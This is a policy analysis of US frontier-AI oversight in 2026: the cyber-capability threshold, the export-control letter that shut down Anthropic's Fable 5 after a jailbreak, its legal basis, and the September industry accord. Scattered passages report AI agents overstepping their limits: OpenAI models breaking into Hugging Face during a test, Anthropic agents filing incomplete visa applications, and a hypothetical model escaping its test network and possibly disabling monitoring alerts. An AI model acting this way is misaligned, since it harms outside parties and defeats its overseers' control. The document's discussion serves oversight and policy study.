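The June order defines covered frontier models by their cyber capabilities alone, so a model that is dangerous in other ways may not be covered. A protein model like ESM3 cannot break into a network, so it would not qualify under the NSA's benchmark, however useful it was to someone designing a pathogen. It would probably have met Biden's separate biological threshold.

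The gap is smaller for general-purpose models. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will often be good at biology too, so the cyber threshold should cover many of the models that biologists would want to test. But the order lets developers attach conditions to the government's use of their models, so a developer could allow only cyber tests. CAISI's agreements cover biological and chemical risks, so most of this work falls to CAISI, which has $10 million a year.

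Loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it, is harder to test for. Evaluators need to know what the model will do without being asked, and capability benchmarks measure only what it can do when asked. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He said, for example, that an evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked a flight correctly may miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

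Government testing before release can come too late to prevent harm from a model that escapes its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. A developer may run a new model internally for months before asking whether it is covered, and the model can escape and do harm in that time, before any government tester has seen it. The order lets developers submit models still under development, but it doesn't call for tests before internal use or for reports of incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

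## Export controls used against a US company's own models

Under the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials can ask a developer to delay a model but cannot require it to. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under a different power, export control law, and that night Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide.

### From launch to withdrawal

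Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyber attacks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and nobody had objected.

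On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain.

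In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

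Lutnick withdrew the restrictions in two steps.

| Letter | Effect |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic needs a licence before either model goes to any foreign country or foreign person |
| 26 June | No licence needed for Mythos 5 to go to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees; Fable 5 stays blocked |
| 30 June | No licence needed for either model |

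In the second letter, Lutnick credited talks that had "yielded significant progress" and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He did not describe these further, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier, an automated filter that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts its success rate against Amazon's technique at over 99 per cent. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On the same day that Lutnick lifted the controls, the company made four commitments:

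- to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Whether or not Lutnick formally required these commitments, he could send another letter at any time, so Anthropic has a reason to keep them.

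### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic already blocked users inside China by checking where they connected from. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign destination, so it barred an American tourist from using Fable in a Paris hotel. It also restricted access by nationality. The export regulations define a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The letter therefore barred a French exchange student in Boston from using Fable.

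The company could not tell these people apart from its other customers because it does not collect data on nationality and the order took effect immediately. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka attributes the lack of nationality data to the company's preference for privacy.

Even a good check would have left a large risk. Suppose that Fable had 100 million users, that half were foreign persons, and that Anthropic had a test that caught 99.9 per cent of them:

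50,000,000 × 0.001 = 50,000 foreign persons still using the model

Civil fines under ECRA can exceed $300,000 per violation, even an unintended one, so fines for 50,000 violations could exceed $15 billion. BIS is very unlikely to seek that much, but a company's lawyers have to consider the possibility.

The letter also covered Anthropic's own staff, many of whom are foreign nationals who need the models for their work. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked Trump for an exemption but did not get one, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

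The shutdown was therefore worldwide partly because Anthropic had not verified its users' nationality. A developer that had done so could have cut off foreigners and kept selling Fable to Americans in the United States, but the jailbreak would have remained just as useful to American criminals. If developers start verifying nationality so that they can keep selling domestically after receiving a similar letter, export controls will become a weaker way of stopping a dangerous release.

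### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest version of the government's case the day after the shutdown. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the safeguards that separate Fable from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix the problem or take the model down. Sacks thought that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon was serious by any definition, and pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the government, such as the one with the Pentagon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

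Other officials complained about Anthropic's behavior. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes one who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that the government had told the company to treat Fable's release as the first test of the June order. An official also said the company had told the government that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that nobody had given the company any details to work on, so it had never refused to fix anything.

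Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning it unlocked only one kind of behaviour, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. The company had warned at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable. It argued that no developer could release a frontier model if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

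Amazon had reported that Fable found some software flaws and wrote code showing how an intruder could exploit one of them. Anthropic later published its own tests of these findings. It found that several weaker models identified the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

The company ran these tests on its own product, but outsiders largely agreed with the results. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Nobody in the government has published evidence that the jailbreak gave access to capabilities that other models lacked.

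Officials may have acted on information they did not disclose. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable. A flaw in Fable's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos from vetted partners, who already had fewer safeguards. It would also explain why he used an export control. But Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

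BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave Congress another explanation in July. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said this evaluation was CAISI's work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how CAISI's work could have justified an emergency recall. CAISI has not published an assessment that would resolve this.

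On the public evidence, Anthropic's technical argument is more convincing than the government's, but the government's complaint about the company's conduct is harder to dismiss. Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down and that it did not do so until it received the letter. An official with a few hours to decide could not know that the jailbreak was narrow, and might reasonably want the model offline while experts checked. That supports a pause of a few days, but it does not explain why Fable was still blocked two weeks later, when Lutnick had already let named organisations use the stronger model.

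Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's figures, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

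### What the letter relied on

Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters often come before a public rule and usually concern weapons of mass destruction. In the Anthropic letter, Lutnick instead cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which covers emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers foreign military intelligence.

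Section 4817 gives the government its best textual argument. It tells Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it gives informing a person that a licence is required as an example of an interim control. But it applies only to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process before he sent the letter. Kessler told Congress in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, because is-informed letters do not require the sign-off from other departments that licences do. That may be true of most is-informed letters, but it doesn't answer the members'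 question about the steps that section 4817 requires before any control.

The government could cite BIS's 2018 request for public comments on AI as a possible emerging technology. But that request covered the whole field, and BIS went on to control only the geospatial software.

The military-intelligence rule is also an odd basis for the restriction. It lets BIS require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military-intelligence user in one of a list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to restrict all foreign persons, wherever they are. The government could reply that anyone can pass on a password, so a Chinese intelligence officer might use an account that somebody opened in Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the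 models' reported offensive abilities give this concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. The argument is also too broad, because a Canadian could pass on almost any useful American product, and BIS could then require a licence for all of them.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The central legal question about the letter is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad uses Fable. If a nurse in Toronto asks Fable to explain a drug interaction, the model produces the answer in a US data centre, and the answer travels to her while the weights stay in the data centre.

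Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that such access is probably not an export. Sharing technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" only if there is a "release" of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable customer never sees the model's weights, design or code. The regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the original source code.

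Applying export controls to users abroad conflicts with BIS's own past advice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that customers do not receive an export merely by using software remotely. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. BIS's November rule on rented chips also addresses remote use, but it relies on control over the chips, which are sent abroad, whereas Fable's weights were on servers that Anthropic's customers could not directly access.

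The government can argue in two ways that using a hosted AI model differs from using other hosted software. One argument relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. A model's answers can therefore help a rival build a model, whereas using payroll software does not teach customers how to build their own. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distillation. But the nurse's question reveals almost nothing about how Fable works, and a rule aimed at distillation would target customers who send millions of questions.

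The other argument, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised as a possibility, treats each answer as the exported technology. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a controlled item, the instructions could be a controlled export, and the user would clearly have received them. The AI company would then be in much the same position as an engineer who emailed those instructions. But Lutnick required a licence for the models regardless of what users asked them, and he named no controlled item that the models might help someone make.

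In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents a more general case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered software and know-how as well as physical goods, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. This is a good reason for Congress to give BIS the power, but it does less to show that Congress has already done so. A bill to let BIS regulate remote access is still pending.

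The letter had a stronger legal basis where it applied to Anthropic's own engineers. A Canadian employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive a release of technology, if the weights are technology that BIS controls. The legal basis would also have been stronger if Anthropic had planned to store a copy of the weights in a data centre abroad. So BIS could plausibly restrict where the model is stored and who inside the company may handle it, while having little authority over the customers.

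Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, thought Lutnick's letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". In that case, Anthropic could have kept Fable running for its customers and waited for the government to sue, but it complied the same evening. It had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation above $900 billion, was already in court with the Pentagon, and could have faced prosecution if it made a mistake.

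Commerce had other options, though the unused list entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, would not have covered hosted use. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical parameters under a holding category for items not yet on the control list, which would at least let every developer know what is controlled. The administration could also have tried the 1977 emergency statute behind the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February. The Treasury uses that statute to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

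### Limits on court review

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech filed a complaint in Washington on 23 June. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It claimed that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA and that Fable's answers count as informational materials.

ECRA's exemption from most of the Administrative Procedure Act makes such cases hard to win. Legion could not simply argue that Lutnick gave no reasons, or that he singled out one developer when others sold models with similar abilities. Either argument would be strong in an ordinary challenge to a regulation.

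Legion could still argue that Lutnick had gone beyond the statute, but a 2025 Supreme Court decision about nuclear waste made that argument harder to win. The Court said that where the usual route to review is closed, a challenger must normally show that the agency did something the statute specifically forbids, not just that the agency's reading of the statute is debatable. It compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. *Loper Bright*, which lets judges decide for themselves what a statute means, may not help much here, because the Court based it on the procedure act, which does not apply to actions under ECRA. A judge who thought that hosted use was probably not an export might therefore still have let the letter stand.

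Timing also helped the government. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, so a court probably has nothing left to block. Legion could argue that Commerce might impose the requirement again, and judges sometimes keep a case alive for that reason. But a letter in force for only 18 days can have most of its effect before a judge hears arguments about it.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

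The US government had tried once before to control what software Americans could share abroad. Until 1996, the State Department listed most encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, so exporting it required an arms licence. Officials feared that strong encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. Companies could export weak encryption fairly freely, usually with 40-bit keys. Netscape, then the leading browser maker, therefore had a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

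Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper has to try.

- 40 bits: 2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 keys
- 128 bits: 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 keys

In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message that Netscape's export version had encrypted. It took him eight days on a network of about 120 computers.

In 1994, under these rules, the State Department let an engineer named Philip Karn export a textbook with the source code of several encryption programs printed in the back, but refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code on it.

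Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge agreed that source code is speech. President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's control list the next year, but Commerce kept a licence requirement, so the case went on.

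In May 1999 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. A requirement to get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which the First Amendment allows only with strict safeguards. The encryption rules lacked those safeguards because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security, applications had no firm deadline for a decision, and no court could review a refusal.

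The judges in *Bernstein* stressed that they were not protecting all software. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place. However, another appeals court held in 2000 that source code has some First Amendment protection.

The Fable letter had some of the same defects. Lutnick set no standard for granting a licence, kept the requirement in force "until further notice", and acted under a statute that leaves little room for court review. But a judge would first have to find that the letter restricted speech. Bernstein wrote his program for other people to read, whereas nobody reads model weights. A customer's interest in receiving Fable's answers looks more like a speech interest, but the government would reply that it was controlling a tool, regardless of what the answers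 said. A claim based on *Bernstein* would be serious but far from certain to succeed.

The lawsuit was only one reason the government gave up most of the encryption controls in January 2000. Foreign companies were selling encryption that American companies could not export. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption to protect their customers, and the software industry had found allies in both parties in Congress. The new rules let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single review.

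Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* concludes that export controls on software are hard to sustain. That conclusion applies only in part to frontier models, because controls are far easier to enforce on a model that stays on its developer's servers than they were on encryption software. An encryption program fits on a floppy disk, and US officials could not recover a copy once it was abroad. Fable runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so the company could withdraw it worldwide in an evening.

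The comparison with encryption applies fully to foreign competition. Licence requirements for encryption mainly moved customers from American developers to foreign ones, and a licence requirement for AI models will do the same if foreign models come close to Mythos. Kimi K2.7 reproduced the exploit that had alarmed officials.

### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of organisations. The company had shown the government what the model could do, and the White House had asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names the government knew. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step and the best route to a wider release within weeks, while it worked with officials on a repeatable process under the June order.

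OpenAI said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to Gold in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The wider launch followed in July, after more work with officials.

No letter from BIS to OpenAI is publicly known, and the June order gave the White House no power to compel OpenAI to comply. But the request came while Anthropic's models were still offline, and refusing it would have risked the same treatment just before a major launch. A delay of a few weeks was less damaging than that, and OpenAI launched without the public fight that Anthropic had been through.

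### Was this de facto licensing?

Licensing is de facto when firms need government approval in practice even though no law requires it. The no-licensing clause in Trump's June order did not cover letters from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

There is good evidence that approval was necessary in June. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. One person familiar with the events called this "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that "companies will not screw with the White House". When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

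The administration's defenders see the restriction as a response to a single emergency. Sacks said the government acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, and Lutnick lifted it within three weeks. The official who spoke of Mythos-level models also said that no other company's model was above that level, so almost the whole industry could continue as before. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases, but told Congress he did not think more regulation meant more national security. On this view, a few targeted letters interfere with business less than a licensing agency would.

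Critics on the right and the left object to the lack of rules. The Cato Institute had earlier worried that officials might use the June order against companies in conflict with them. The Fable letter gave that worry more substance because it went to a company that was suing the Pentagon, although nobody has shown that the lawsuit was the reason. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policy now comes in private letters to single companies instead of public rules that treat everyone alike. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's criticism that the government has enormous power over frontier models and no coherent legal framework for using it.

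In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the US government treated models with cyber capabilities near those of Mythos in June 2026. One developer lost its product after declining a request to withdraw it, and the next accepted a request to limit its launch. The term fits other models less well, and it suggests a more orderly process than the one that existed. An applicant for an ordinary licence knows what it has to show, when it will get an answer and how to appeal, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had to work these things out in daily talks with officials who could change their minds.

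The arrangement also depends on the government's threat staying credible. Developers complied with a legal theory that may well be wrong because challenging it would have hurt them more than complying. A company with less to lose could ignore the next letter and let the government defend its reading of "export" in court. If the government lost, it would keep some control over where developers store their weights and which employees may handle them, but it could no longer use an export letter to end public access to a hosted model.

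## The September 2026 accord and the task force that follows it up

Anthropic made its commitments to the government in June 2026, at the end of an 18-day ban on its best models. On 29 September, with no ban in force, President Trump got executives from six companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about how companies should check their own models. He had invited nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI.

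### What the companies promised

The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks:

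1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
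4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Larkspur, the imagined developer of the Heron model, might apply them like this. During a test, Heron tries to log in to a computer outside the test network. A monitoring program blocks it and alerts an engineer. The internal team discovers that the engineer read the alert two days late, and changes who is on call. A few months later, the auditor stages a similar attempt without warning to see how long the response takes now. The board committee reads both reports and gives management a deadline for fixing any remaining problems.

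Banks and listed companies manage financial risk in much the same way. But auditors of company accounts work to detailed standards, and a regulator can fine those who ignore them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Larkspur could therefore hire a firm that tests only whether alerts reach an engineer, not whether Heron could switch them off.

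The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. If Larkspur's committee read a damning audit and let the release go ahead, the company would be breaking its promise, but it would not be breaking the law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promised to carry them out regardless.

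They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Agreeing on a common safety test would rarely cause antitrust problems, but agreeing on release dates might, unless the Defense Production Act protected the companies.

### The executive order of the same day

That evening, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order is about vocabulary, although its title suggests a link with the accord. Trump justified the change by saying that the technology is "not artificial" but very powerful, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

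The order, published in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, imposes no duty on any company and does not mention the accord. For now, it gives "super intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute, and existing regulations and contracts keep their wording. The only provision that might matter later gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition based on what the most advanced systems can do. Only Congress could put that definition into a statute. If it did, laws that now cover all AI might cover more or less than they do today.

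### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, in Trump's first term. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs:

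- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the failed talks with Anthropic
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth are members of the task force. David Sacks, who defended the export ban on Fable, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump also promised the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

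The task force can recommend measures but has no statutory power to impose them, though its members have such powers in their own offices. Ferguson's commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, and Hegseth has already excluded one AI developer from defence work.

The members adopted a charter at their first meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, describes this as the start of a 120-day period, which would make their report to Trump due around 12 February 2027. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. This brief is wider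 than that of the June order, which defined covered models only by their cyber capabilities. Sacks co-chairs the council, so he will help write the advice and then discuss it with the task force.

Incident reporting seems to be the most advanced part of the work. According to MeriTalk, Clayton called it a central priority in a television interview on 17 October and said the force was considering mandatory reports. He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force had by then told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

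According to press accounts of the charter, the task force will examine whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The last category would need a narrow definition. If a model had 100 million users and one in a thousand tried a jailbreak on a given day, its developer would have to report 100,000 attempts. Officials would get far fewer, much more useful reports if developers had to report only attempts that succeed and unlock something dangerous.

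A president might be able to impose a basic duty of this kind without waiting for Congress. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect test results, could also support a demand for incident reports, though the same legal doubts would apply.

### The milestones of 3 December

The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, when members of the task force met representatives of the six companies. SpaceX represented xAI. The table combines the White House's wording as reported by CNA and by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

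| Milestone | Date | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Only if the company describes the team |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Yes, if the company or the auditor announces it |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Yes, because the company has to announce it |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Only if the company publishes them |
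| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Partly. Listed companies often disclose how many times a committee met, but not what it heard |

The White House's wording is softer in places than The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), which calls these firm deadlines. Each company "will aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January. The companies need only a plan for the technical controls by December, and that plan could run for years. The minimum standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt different ones and still meet the deadline.

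Publishing a few details would make most of this verifiable. Larkspur could disclose its auditor's name, the scope of the auditor's access and the date of the committee's meeting without telling an attacker anything useful about Heron. The deadlines fall shortly before the task force's report is due, so its members will know who has missed them when they decide whether to recommend compulsory measures.

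### What happened to the promises of 2023

The White House sought similar promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden. They agreed, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, report publicly on what their models can do and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Other companies joined later, and Apple became the sixteenth a year after the first group, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*. All of the six companies behind the 2026 accord except xAI had signed the earlier commitments.

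FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* summarises a summer 2024 review of the commitments by *MIT Technology Review*, which found some progress on testing, cybersecurity, watermarks and research into social risks, but less on public reports about what models can do and on ways for outsiders to report problems.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each of the 16 companies on what it had publicly disclosed.

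| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Average overall score | 52% |
| Average score for securing model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on securing weights, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent. These scores measure disclosure, so they are an uncertain guide to conduct. A company might guard its weights closely but have good reason not to reveal how, and another might publish a policy that its staff ignore. Some of the 16, such as Adobe and Salesforce, had less to report because they do not build models at the frontier. Even so, companies that wanted credit for keeping their promises had a strong incentive to publish evidence, and the signatories earned on average only about half the available points.

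It is also hard to tell how much the promises changed. Google and Salesforce published updates on their progress, but FedScoop cautions that companies may have done much of the work without the White House's encouragement. Developers have their own reason to test models for dangerous capabilities, since testing helps them avoid embarrassment.

The companies had said that their commitments would last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. When FedScoop asked all 16 after the November 2024 election whether they would stick to them, only some, including Inflection AI, said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, predicted that safety and compliance would lose priority under Trump. His repeal of Biden's order supports her prediction, but the accord and the testing agreements that CAISI renewed and extended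 in 2026 count against it.

The promises about oversight have become more specific since 2023, when the companies agreed to arrange outside testing. They now have to hire an auditor by a set date and report to a committee of directors. But the accord's four layers include no promise to protect model weights, the weakest area in Wang and colleagues' results, or to report to the public. Researchers could score the 2023 commitments only because companies had published something, so compliance with the accord may be harder to measure.

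### What could make the promises bind

Publicity is the easiest form of pressure to apply, and it works best when a promise is precise enough for someone to catch a company breaking it. On 1 January 2027, for example, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be newsworthy. Journalists have no comparable question to ask about "robust" controls, because every company will say that it has them.

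The government could turn the promises into contract terms. An agency that buys Claude or Gemini might make an annual external audit a condition of the sale. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach of an important condition can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Such a term could lead to another dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, although both might object less to an audit than to a term about weapons.

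The threat of harsher government action has more precedent. Three months after the companies promised Biden that they would share information about risks, he ordered developers of the largest models to report their test results. In 2026 OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request while Anthropic's models were still under an export ban. These threats worked because officials wanted something they could see, such as a report or a delayed release. If a company quietly cut its internal safety team from thirty people to three, officials would have nothing to react to until something went wrong.

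Kupor seems aware of the problem. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he rejected waiting for companies to certify their own work in an October interview on CNBC. He suggested that outside auditors report to boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. He has not said what power officials would use to inspect a company that refused.

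For enforcement, he points to existing law. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* describes plans to work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC, and adds that legal experts doubt whether laws on hacking and product liability fit AI models. The main federal hacking statute punishes a person who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation. If an agent breaks into a company's network during a test and nobody at the developer meant it to, prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

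### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's power over deception is better suited to broken promises. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a company tells customers that it follows a voluntary scheme, the claim must be true. Between 2000 and 2015 American companies could declare that they followed European privacy principles under a scheme called Safe Harbor. The FTC brought dozens of cases over false declarations, mostly against companies whose membership had lapsed.

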